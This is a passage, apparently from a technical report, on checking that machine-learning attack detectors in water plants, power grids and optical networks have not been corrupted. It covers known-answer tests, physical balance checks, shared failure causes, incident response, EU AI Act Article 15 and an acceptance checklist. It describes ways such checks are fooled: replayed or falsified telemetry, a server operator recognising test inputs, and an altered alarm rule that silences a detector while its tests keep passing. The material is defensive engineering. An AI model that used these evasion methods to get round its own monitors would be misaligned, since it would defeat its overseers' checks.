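A known-answer test feeds the running detector stored inputs whose correct outputs are known, and compares. For a detector like the ones at Chalmers, it could work as follows:

1. An engineer selects recorded normal periods and recordings of every attack that the detector should catch.
2. An approved copy of the detector scores these records on a separate testing computer, which stores the scores and alarms as the reference.
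3. Every minute, the testing computer sends some of the records to the live detector. They take the same route as real telemetry, under the name of a channel reserved for tests.
4. The live detector calculates the features and the score, then applies its threshold and its rule of three flags in ten records.
5. The testing computer compares each score and alarm with the reference and checks that they arrived on time.
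6. If anything differs by more than rounding, the testing computer raises an integrity alarm, which tells staff that the detector is unreliable.

The test alarms should travel as far as the control-room system, which hides them from the operator at the last step. The database must mark the test records so that no program later trains on them. Tests should be frequent because an attacker may need the detector to fail for only a few minutes. An hourly test has a one-in-six chance of falling within a ten-minute fault, while a test every minute is certain to catch it.

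The number of test records needed depends on how many decisions the fault changes. Suppose it changes the decision on 5 per cent of attack records. A stored attack record chosen at random then has a 95 per cent chance of giving the usual result, so the chance that at least one of 60 records reveals the fault is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If the fault changes only 1 per cent of decisions, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one changed decision requires 299 records. If it changes 0.1 per cent, the same chance requires 2,995. These records should come from separate attacks where possible.

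It would take at least 91 real attacks to notice a five-point fall in recall. A known-answer test can reveal a fault without waiting for attacks, because an intact detector always gives the same answer to the same record. A single changed answer shows that something is wrong, even if overall recall has not changed.

Comparing scores can reveal faults that comparing alarms misses. Suppose a fault lowers every score by 0.05, the threshold is 0.5, and all 60 stored attack records normally score above 0.6. The detector still flags all 60, so its recall in the test is 100 per cent. But a weaker attack that used to score 0.53 now scores 0.48 and raises no alarm. Comparing a single stored record's score with its normal score would reveal this fault.

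*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) measured this advantage on image classifiers running on rented cloud servers. In one test, a model's weights had been secretly compressed from 32 to 8 bits to save storage. A single specially computed test image revealed the change in 50 per cent of trials when the owner saw only the model's answer, and in 71 per cent when the owner saw the probability of every class to two decimal places.

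### What a known-answer test can miss

Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a score. A new library version or a different type of processor can cause such changes, and an exact comparison would then raise false integrity alarms. With eight-byte numbers, the differences are normally far smaller than a billionth, so the owner can ignore any below a millionth. A fault that small matters only if a score lies almost exactly on the threshold. Integer arithmetic avoids these rounding differences. When Rahaman and colleagues compared their protected integer chip with a reference calculation, the outputs matched bit for bit on all 100 images.

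A more serious limit is that the test reveals only faults that change the network's output on the stored inputs. If one neuron in the Chalmers network outputs zero for every test record, an attacker can set its weight in the output stage to any finite number without changing any test score. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (2019) describes a related gap in deeper networks. If two connected neurons are never active in the same test, no test reveals a change to the weight between them, even if each neuron is active in some test.

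Changes aimed at one kind of input are therefore hard to find with a few ordinary examples. He and colleagues retrained a traffic-sign classifier so that it misread stop signs but still recognised the other signs. Two ordinary images revealed the change in only 10.6 per cent of trials, while two images computed to make the classifier's output especially sensitive to its weights revealed it every time. However, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, found that a dishonest server operator can often tell such sensitive inputs from ordinary ones and return the correct answers for them.

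The owner of a small detector can use many ordinary records instead. A laptop can score all the Chalmers records for one channel in under a second, so the testing computer could send a few dozen every minute and the whole collection every hour. This would still miss a fault that affects only attacks nobody has recorded. A checksum of the weights does not depend on test inputs, so it complements this test.

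A test can also bypass the part that is corrupted, depending on where its records enter:

| Where the test record enters | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|
| The model | Receiver, telemetry link, collector, feature calculation |
| The feature calculation | Receiver, telemetry link, collector |
| The telemetry collector | Receiver and telemetry link |
| The fibre, as a weak test signal on a spare channel | Receivers of the other channels |

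Only the last of these covers the whole path from the light to the alarm. It needs a technician and special equipment, so it suits yearly maintenance better than a test every minute.

The arithmetic circuits in specialised AI chips also need testing, because a fault may affect only some of them. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes a chip that runs four short tests whenever it loads new weights. In simulation, these tests and the weights of an image classifier's first layer revealed 88.7 per cent of possible stuck signals. The share rose quickly over the next layers and levelled off after the seventh. It cannot reach 100 per cent because the weights do not exercise every circuit.

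In *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026), an ordinary processor next to the AI chip repeats part of the chip's work. In one small network, repeating 5 per cent of the multiplications was enough to catch every wrong answer that the injected faults caused. Other networks may need a different share, according to the paper.

### Physical balance checks

The detector can pass every known-answer test while its telemetry is false, because the test records come from storage. To notice false telemetry, the operator needs evidence from another source, and the laws of physics can provide some. Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise its level, so

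change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked with a small water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security tests. In one of the attacks they list, the intruder raises a tank's reported level by 1 millimetre a second to make the pumps empty it.

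A balance check would catch this attack quickly. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and 6 cubic metres an hour flow both in and out. The level should stay constant, but the reported level rises by 60 millimetres a minute. If both flow meters are accurate to 1 per cent, their combined error accounts for at most 1 millimetre a minute. If each level reading is accurate to 5 millimetres, the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 10 millimetres. The false rise exceeds these errors after about 11 seconds.

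An intruder who controls all three readings can choose values that balance. Replaying a recording of normal operation, as Stuxnet did, would also pass the check, and the intruder would not need to calculate anything, because the recorded flows and levels balanced when they were measured.

Jia and colleagues tested this kind of combined deception. The Singapore plant's controllers check 23 fixed rules, for example that the inlet valve must be open within 12 seconds of the level falling to 500 millimetres. A neural network on a separate supervisory system checks for unusual behaviour. The researchers assumed an insider who knew the network and could alter the data between the sensors and the controllers, which both checks depended on. The false readings reduced the network's accuracy by around 50 per cent on average and passed the rule checks.

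At least one reading should therefore reach the operator by a separate route. In a water plant, this could be a float switch with its own wire to a warning lamp, or a glass gauge that staff read themselves.

### Network timing as extra evidence

The timing of the messages that carry measurements can also provide evidence of an attack. Starke, Nagaraj and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Layered Distributed Data-Driven Framework for Enhanced Smart Grid Cyber-Physical Security*, simulated one day in a 118-node power grid. Every four seconds, their detector received voltages, power flows, the times between messages, and transmission delays. In the hardest test, the simulated attackers falsified measurements in which conventional checks have difficulty detecting errors.

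| Data the detector used | Recall, % |
|---|---|
| Grid measurements | 32.2 |
| Times between messages | 76.0 |
| Transmission delays | 68.7 |
| All three | 99.8 |

The improvement came with more false alarms. The published figures imply about 35 on a day without attacks, compared with fewer than one when using the grid measurements alone.

The simulation also favoured the combined detector, because Starke and colleagues assumed that attackers who inject false data send extra messages, which disturbs the timing. An intruder who changes the values inside a sensor before it sends its usual message might leave the timing unchanged. The result shows how much a new kind of evidence can improve detection when an attack affects that evidence, but not how often real attacks affect it.

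Combining two methods that read the same data gives a smaller benefit. Most of the same researchers had tested this earlier on a simulated grid of the same design. *Hybrid data-driven physics model-based framework for enhanced cyber-physical smart grid security* (Ruben, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2019) combined a method based on the physics of the grid with one that learns normal patterns. The chance that a random attack record scored higher than a random normal one was 0.94 for the physics-based method, 0.95 for the learned one and 0.97 for both together. The two studies used different attacks and measures, so their gains aren't directly comparable. But both methods in the earlier study relied on nearly the same measurements, so an intruder who falsified those convincingly could deceive both.

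### How much a second detector helps

Suppose that two detectors each miss 5 per cent of attacks and that their failures are independent. If staff act on an alarm from either one, the pair misses only 0.05², or 0.25 per cent, of attacks, but raises almost twice as many false alarms as a single detector. If staff act only when both detectors raise an alarm, false alarms become rare, but recall drops from 95 to about 90 per cent.

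A shared cause of failure, such as a false data feed, can remove most of this gain. If it blinds both detectors in a share c of attacks, and each independently misses 5 per cent of the rest, the chance that both miss is

c + (1 − c) × 0.05².

| Attacks in which a shared cause blinds both | One detector misses | Both miss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.25% | 20-fold |
| 1% | 5.95% | 1.25% | 4.8-fold |
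| 5% | 9.75% | 5.2% | 1.9-fold |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 1.05-fold |

If two detectors share a feed, an attacker who knows about the feed will target it every time, and the second detector will then add nothing, however good it is. An accident might affect the feed in only one attack out of a hundred.

A shared library can cause the same problem. If both detectors use the same version of scikit-learn, a bug in it can give two different models wrong scores on the same record. Other shared causes are easy to overlook, such as a common clock or an update server that installs the same faulty file on both machines.

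The same limit applies inside a single device. *NAPER* (2025) describes a scheme that keeps several redundant models in memory and uses the undamaged ones to repair a damaged one. It can repair any number of flipped bits, as long as the flips in each layer affect only one model.

To find shared causes of failure, the owner can trace both detectors' paths from sensor to alarm and mark every part they share. Two neural networks on separate computers might still share the receiver, the collector and the control-room display. Replacing one of these parts usually helps more than adding a third detector that depends on all of them.

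### Choosing a response

Staff cannot tell from a failed integrity check whether a physical attack is in progress. An intruder may have disabled the detector just before starting one, so staff should first check the equipment using gauges, independent sensors or a visit. The next step depends on the process. The comparison below is a general judgement, since costs differ greatly between plants.

| Response | Main advantage | Main danger | Where it fits |
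|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with a warning | No interruption | A subtle attack goes unnoticed | Damage would be slow or easy to repair |
| Fall back to simple rules | Still catches large deviations automatically | The rules may read the same false data | The process has clear physical limits |
| Operate manually | Staff can use gauges and their own judgement | Slow, tiring and open to human error | The telemetry is false and trained staff are on site |
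| Shut down | Stops most physical damage | Loss of service, and risk during the restart | Severe damage is likely and a safe stop exists |

A rough calculation can help with the choice. If p is the probability that a physical attack is under way, D the damage it would cause and C the cost of a shutdown, stopping the process pays when

p × D > C.

Suppose a shutdown costs €50,000 and would prevent damage of €2 million. A shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above 2.5 per cent. If 1 per cent of failed known-answer tests accompany a physical attack, the expected damage after a failed test is €20,000 and a cheaper response is better. If the balance check also fails, the probability might be 20 per cent, which raises the expected damage to €400,000. Independent evidence can change the decision, although the owner can only estimate these probabilities.

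### False integrity alarms

Some attackers want the integrity alarm to go off. If every failed check stops the plant, an intruder can shut it down without touching the pumps. This is easier than silencing the detector, because the intruder doesn't have to find a bit that hides attacks. When the owner compares hashes, flipping any bit of the model makes the check fail.

An attacker may also trigger integrity alarms until the staff switch off the check or the detector, as they might after too many false attack alarms. Widening the check's tolerance would reduce these alarms, but it would also let the attacker make larger changes undetected.

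To limit this danger, a program should respond to the first failure automatically by reloading the model and repeating the test. With a small model, this takes a second or so and repairs an accidental bit flip before anyone has to make a decision. The program should also record each failure, because otherwise an intruder could repeatedly corrupt the model unnoticed. After a second failure within, say, a day, the owner could move the detector to a spare computer and investigate the old one.

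An automatic shutdown should require evidence from the process itself, such as a water level beyond a safe limit, and not just a failed known-answer test. Switching off the integrity check should require two people's approval, and the check should come back on automatically after a few hours.

### A decision table for a water plant

A hypothetical plant has a tank like the one above, with flow meters at the inlet and outlet, a level sensor, two pumps and a machine-learning detector. Its controllers apply simple rules similar to those in Singapore. For example, they switch both pumps off within two seconds when the reported level falls to 250 millimetres. The tank also has a glass gauge, and float switches at 250 and 1,100 millimetres with their own wiring.

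| Known-answer test | Balance check | Gauge and float switches | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Holds | Agree with the reported level | Normal operation |
| Fails once | Holds | Agree | Continue under the simple rules with a warning; reload and retest |
| Fails again after reloading | Holds | Agree | Keep the rules, read the gauge every 15 minutes, move the detector to a spare computer |
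| Passes or fails | Fails | Agree | Look for a leak or a false flow reading; continue under the rules |
| Passes or fails | Holds or fails | Contradict the reported level | Manual operation by the gauge |
| Passes or fails | Holds or fails | Level beyond a float switch, and staff can't correct it | Shut down: stop the pumps if it is too low, close the inlet if it is too high |

When the gauge contradicts the reported level, falling back to the simple rules would be a mistake, because they use the reported level and a falsely high reading would keep the pumps running until the tank was empty. Passing a known-answer test doesn't show that the reported level is right, because the detector may be working correctly on false data.

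The water plant has a good fallback because a tank has clear limits, but an optical network lacks one because simple limits on its measurements do not catch attacks reliably. The network's operator would probably keep the traffic running with a warning, watch the error rates for signs of strong jamming, and move the most sensitive connections to another route until the detector works again.

### Restoring trust in the detector

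If the integrity alarm persists or an intruder may be responsible, staff should copy the detector's memory and logs to another computer before reloading the detector. Reloading overwrites the corrupted values, which are the best evidence of what happened. In the proton experiment, a scheduled reload ended the series of "bird" answers, and Memon and colleagues could not identify the cause.

The detector's computer should also send its logs to another machine as soon as it creates them. In the same run of the experiment, the record of answers was missing for eight completed blocks, which were the only completed blocks in which the chip had reported correcting a memory error. These records would have been the most useful, and the researchers do not know why they disappeared.

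*Reloading* works only if it replaces the corrupted part. The classifier stopped working seven times during the experiment. Restarting a program fixed two of these failures, and four needed a reboot or a reset of the board. In the remaining case, the computer worked again only after the team stopped the beam and switched the power off and on. The reload after the "bird" answers replaced the model and the chip's configuration but not the operating system or most of the memory, and the next block failed to finish. The record does not show whether the reload removed the original fault.

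If a fault appears accidental, staff can start with the least disruptive step and repeat the known-answer test after each one. If an intruder may be responsible, they should install approved software on a clean computer straight away, because a program with full rights can survive a reboot. They also need to change the passwords and close the route the intruder used, or the same attack will work again.

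*Retesting* should cover all the stored records, including every attack type, and trigger at least one alarm that reaches the control room. A detector that passes could run alongside a spare for a few days while staff compare the two detectors' scores.

*Reviewing the period of blindness* shows whether a physical attack took place while the detector was unreliable. This period starts at the last test the detector passed, because the fault may have occurred just afterwards. A test that runs every minute leaves one or two records per channel to review, while a daily test on a network with 100 channels may leave 144,000 records in total. A clean detector can score that many in about nine seconds at the speed of the Chalmers laptop.

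The review requires the raw measurements. Stored scores are useless because the damaged detector produced them, and stored features may be wrong if the standardization constants were corrupted. If an intruder could also write to the database, the staff need to check it against independent records, such as gauge readings in a logbook or the running hours on the pumps' meters.

After repairing a detector that learns while in use, the staff should also restore its stored averages and threshold from before the last passed test, then run the later records through it again in order. The detector that Starke and colleagues tested updates its model of normal operation with every record it classifies as normal, and sets its threshold from the last 90 such records, which span six minutes at one record every four seconds. If a fault makes it classify attack records as normal, six minutes of attack can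 replace all 90, and the threshold will still treat the attack as normal after the fault is repaired.

If this second scoring raises an alarm, staff should inspect the equipment even if everything seems normal by then, because an attacker may have left a device on the fibre or a changed setting in a pump controller.

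## What standards and laws require, and how to judge a detector acceptable

A component that people trust to report attacks must itself resist attack, and its failures must be visible. Computer security has had a strict form of this requirement since Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file or another resource, and allows or blocks it. It has to meet three conditions:

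- It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it controls cannot change it.
- The computer must invoke it at every attempt, with no way around it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Signed files and a hash check before each score bring a detector close to being tamper-proof, although continual learning makes this harder.

Constant invocation is harder to guarantee. A program can reach a file only through the reference monitor, so it loses access if the monitor stops working. But a detector usually runs alongside a process that continues without it, so the owner needs another machine to flag any record that goes unscored.

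Complete analysis is the hardest requirement for a learned model to meet, even one as small as the 26-kilobyte Chalmers network. An engineer can verify a reference monitor because its access rules define the correct answer in every case. Nobody has a comparable definition of which combinations of 31 measurements mean jamming, and anyone who had one could write it down as rules instead of training a model. An engineer can prove that a bit flip leaves the model's answer unchanged, but not that the answer was correct. Evidence of correctness has to come from tests on attacks, which carry sampling uncertainty.

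### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. They must also withstand outsiders who try to change their outputs "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". This wording covers the computing platform, because a flipped bit is a fault in the system and memory open to Rowhammer is a vulnerability.

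The Article's narrower list of AI-specific attacks covers poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but doesn't mention memory or processors. A supplier who works only from that list could leave out the hardware. *Recital 76*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, helps somewhat by including the underlying computing infrastructure among the things attackers can exploit.

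Article 15 requires suppliers to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but it does not prescribe a metric. A detector can have high accuracy and still miss attacks, so a buyer should ask for the recall on each type of attack and the false-positive rate. For systems that keep learning, Article 15 also requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The power-grid detector that Starke and colleagues tested has such a loop.

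The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the EU AI Act does not clearly define these terms. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in the provisions. Vague terms allow weak evidence of compliance. For example, the institute counts containers, which package a program with its libraries, as a measure towards Article 15 because they isolate the program. But containers on one computer share its memory chips, so they do not stop Rowhammer.

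A supplier can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act through the EU's separate law on products with digital elements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms this. The system must still withstand errors and faults.

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's own list of uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards are ready.

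Detectors already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A plant could therefore buy such a detector in 2029 without the supplier having to provide any of the evidence that Article 15 requires, though the plant can still demand that evidence in the contract.

### Whether an attack detector counts as high-risk

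These duties may not apply to an attack detector. The Act's list covers AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". A supplier could claim this exclusion by describing its detector as a cybersecurity product.

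The 2026 amendment weakens that claim. Under the new definition, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The supplier could answer that a failed detector harms nobody unless a physical attack follows. But a fire alarm also matters only when there is a fire, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI system that controls fire alarms in a computing centre as high-risk. Its other examples include these:

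| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Grid anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Grid anomaly detection whose findings an operator checks | No |
| Outage warnings, as one precaution among several | No |
| Monitoring of a grid's communication network for intruders | No |

The two examples of grid anomaly detection are hard to tell apart. The reason for excluding the second is weak for an attack detector, because an operator can check only what the detector reports, not the attacks it misses. Similarly, the Commission points out that a wrong outage warning causes no outage, which addresses false alarms but not missed warnings.

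A detector that monitors pressure and pump speed in a waterworks is probably high-risk, especially if the supplier sells it as protection for the pumps. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists "monitoring and detecting situations which may directly lead to physical harm" among the safety functions in the Commission's draft guidelines. A detector for jamming in an optical network is probably not high-risk, because jamming degrades a service and rarely endangers people or property. The Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

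These classifications could still change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A detector's classification determines its supplier's legal obligations but is not evidence that the detector works.

### Guidance and standards for industrial systems

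In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) warns that attackers can manipulate "data, models, and deployment software", which covers changed settings, replaced models and tampered libraries. It does not mention bit flips or other hardware faults.

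Much of the agencies' advice suits detectors well. They recommend testing first on separate equipment and later with real hardware connected. They advise owners to log the system's inputs and outputs, keep a known good state to restore from, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to automation without AI. Owners should also know how the number of false positives compares with the number of real events. The agencies note that current AI standards mostly address office-type computing, so certification under one of them may be little evidence that a detector is suitable for a pumping station.

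The US standards institute NIST published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025, which provides a vocabulary but imposes no duties. It sorts attacks on predictive models, the kind that detectors use, into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. The taxonomy covers part of the computing platform, because it includes attackers who can control the model or its source code, including third-party libraries. It has no separate class for memory and processor faults.

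IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, covers the platform much more fully. Its requirements include access control, system integrity and availability, and are set at four levels according to the attacker's skill and resources. It also requires a way to verify security functions during acceptance tests and maintenance and, at the highest level, during normal operation too. A known-answer test does this for a detector. The series was not written to measure how well a trained model recognises attacks.

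Functional safety, the engineering of equipment that prevents accidents, comes closest to requiring that failures be visible. Under its basic standard, IEC 61508, designers estimate how often the hardware fails and what share of dangerous failures the self-tests reveal. Those estimates cover random failures, not faults chosen by an attacker. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how far existing safety methods can cover AI and describes simpler components without AI that supervise a model. The report is only advisory.

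| Text | Inputs and data | Computing platform | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Names poisoning and adversarial examples | General wording on faults and vulnerabilities | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| CISA guidance | Data quality, poisoning, access to data | Models and software, but no hardware faults | Voluntary |
| NIST taxonomy | Its main subject | Model and source code | Vocabulary only |
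| IEC 62443 | Integrity of data in transit | Its main subject | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it |
| IEC 61508 and TR 5469 | Some advice in TR 5469 | Random hardware failures | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires them |

No single standard or law covers both an attacker flipping a chosen bit and the effect on the detector's recall. To cover both, an owner has to combine a platform standard such as IEC 62443 with fault tests on the detector.

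### A hardened detector or an advisory one

An owner with a limited budget can spend it on making the detector as hard to attack as possible, or can use the detector only for advice and rely for safety on simpler, independent devices such as relief valves and speed limiters. EU law does not settle the choice, because Article 15 of the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness and security. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching such measures to the risk.

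One argument for simple devices is that they can meet Anderson's condition of complete testing. An engineer can test a speed limiter at every speed that matters, and if the limiter has its own sensor, false telemetry doesn't reach it. CISA and its partners caution that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They also advise owners who are thinking of buying an AI system to consider first whether an established method meets the need.

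The case for hardening is that simple devices do not stop every attack. Suppose that 80 per cent of the attacks that could wreck a pump overspeed it, and that a limiter stops 99 per cent of these but does nothing against the remaining 20 per cent. Suppose also that the detector misses 5 per cent of all attacks, that the two fail independently, and that staff stop every attack the detector reports. The share of attacks that cause damage is then

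0.05 × (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2) ≈ 1.0%.

| Protection | Attacks that cause damage, % |
|---|---|
| Limiter only | 20.8 |
| Detector only | 5.0 |
| Limiter and detector | 1.0 |
| Limiter, detector, and a second device that stops half of the other attacks | 0.5 |
| Limiter and a hardened detector that misses 1% | 0.2 |

With the limiter in place, 96 per cent of the remaining damage comes from attacks that it does not cover. An attacker who knows about the limiter will always choose one of these, which leaves the detector as the only defence. Hardening is therefore most valuable against severe attacks that no simple device can stop, and the case for it is strongest in optical networks, where simple limits are unreliable. An advisory detector with the cheap protections is enough for attacks that a simple device does stop.

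Staff may also come to rely on an advisory detector without anyone deciding that they should. The agencies warn that operators who depend on AI can miss safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. An owner can check for this by asking whether the plant would run for a month at the same safety margins with the detector off. If not, the staff already rely on the detector, so it is no longer only advisory and needs the stronger evidence.

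### An acceptance checklist

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists evidence, such as documented error rates and completed robustness reports, as yes-or-no items. A supplier can answer yes even if the reported results are bad, so an acceptance checklist also needs to list the results that justify refusing a detector.

| Item | Evidence | Refuse if |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and deadlines | List of attacks, how fast each does damage, and what else stops it | A severe attack is missing |
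| Recall | Separate attacks of each type, none used in training | The result could be due to luck |
| False alarms | Several weeks of normal operation on site | Staff cannot investigate them all |
| Single faults | Fault-injection results for every stored number, including the alarm rule | One undetected fault can hide an attack |
| Files and settings | Attempts to load altered and outdated files | The detector accepts any of them |
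| Telemetry | Replayed and falsified readings | No independent source contradicts them |
| Timing | Alarm times while other programs load the computer | An alarm can come too late |
| Visible failure | An unannounced drill that corrupts the running detector | No integrity alarm sounds in time |
| Response and repair | A drill without the detector, then a retest after restoring it | Staff cannot manage without it |
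| Updates | A written rule on which tests to repeat | The supplier can change the model without them |

Good results on one item cannot make up for a failure on another, because an attacker will use the weakest point.

Luck matters most for recall, because staged attacks are expensive and suppliers tend to show few of them. If the true recall is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is pⁿ. The lowest recall that is still plausible, with 95 per cent confidence, is the value for which pⁿ = 0.05:

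| Attacks staged, all caught | Recall is at least |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1% |
| 30 | 90.5% |
| 59 | 95.0% |

If the detector misses one attack, it takes 93 attacks instead of 59 to show a recall of 95 per cent.

### A detector for a pumping station

A hypothetical water company wants to buy a detector for a pumping station. The detector scores one record a minute and raises an alarm after three flags in ten records. The company worries that an intruder could overdrive a pump, close a valve against a running pump, or switch the pumps on and off until the motors overheat. Each attack takes 20 minutes to do damage and staff need eight minutes to stop it, so an alarm must come within 12 minutes of the start. A speed limiter with its own sensor would stop the overdriving, and a spring-loaded relief valve would let water past the closed valve. Only the detector would reveal the switching attack.

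The company requires 95 per cent recall for each attack, with 95 per cent confidence. It stages the attacks at different speeds and loads, and stops each one before it does harm.

| Item | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, overdriving | 95% | 60 of 60 caught, so at least 95.1% | Pass |
| Recall, closed valve | 95% | 60 of 60 caught, so at least 95.1% | Pass |
| Recall, switching | 95% | 20 of 20 caught, so at least 86.1% | Not shown |
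| False alarms | 3 a week | 6 in 30 days | Pass |
| Single faults | None may hide an attack undetected | 61 of 4,448 flips hid attacks, and the hash check revealed all 61 | Incomplete |
| Files and settings | Reject altered and outdated files | Rejected two altered models, accepted an altered alarm rule | Fail |
| Telemetry | Contradict a false reading within 12 minutes | Power meter did so after 2 minutes | Pass |
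| Timing | Alarm within 12 minutes | Slowest alarm under load after 7 minutes | Pass |
| Visible failure | Integrity alarm within 2 minutes | 1 minute for a changed weight, none for the altered rule | Fail |
| Response and repair | One shift without the detector, then a full retest | Staff completed the shift, and the restored detector passed | Pass |
| Updates | Repeat all tests | Supplier agreed in the contract | Pass |

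The power meter provides an independent check on the speed reading because a centrifugal pump's power draw rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A pump at 110 per cent of its normal speed draws about 1.33 times its normal power (1.1³). An intruder who falsifies the speed reading would also have to falsify the meter's reading, and the meter has its own wiring.

Six false alarms in 30 days is a rate of 1.4 a week. Even if chance made that month unusually quiet, the true rate is probably below 2.8 a week. At 1.4 a week, this detector would raise about 365 false alarms over five years, so if the station is attacked once in that time, about one alarm in 366 is real. Staff will take alarms seriously only if they can check each one quickly, which they can do for overdriving by looking at the power meter.

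The company should refuse the detector in its present form. The incomplete item and both failures occurred because the supplier left the alarm rule out of the signed package, the hash and the fault tests. During the drill, the testers silenced the detector by shortening the alarm window from ten records to two. The supplier's known-answer test kept passing because it fed its records straight into the model and compared only the scores.

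There is also too little evidence on the switching attack, the one attack that only the detector would reveal. Just 20 of the 140 staged attacks were of this kind. The supplier can truthfully advertise that the detector caught all 140, and the pooled figure would support a recall of at least 97.9 per cent, but not for switching attacks alone.

To have the detector reconsidered, the supplier must extend the signature and the hash to cover the alarm rule, repeat the fault tests with the rule included, and send the test records along the full route to the alarm. The company must then either stage 39 more switching attacks and have the detector catch every one, or fit each motor with a separately wired timer relay that blocks a restart for ten minutes. The relay is probably cheaper, and an engineer can test it completely in an afternoon. With the relays in place and the alarm rule protected,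 the company could accept the detector in an advisory role.
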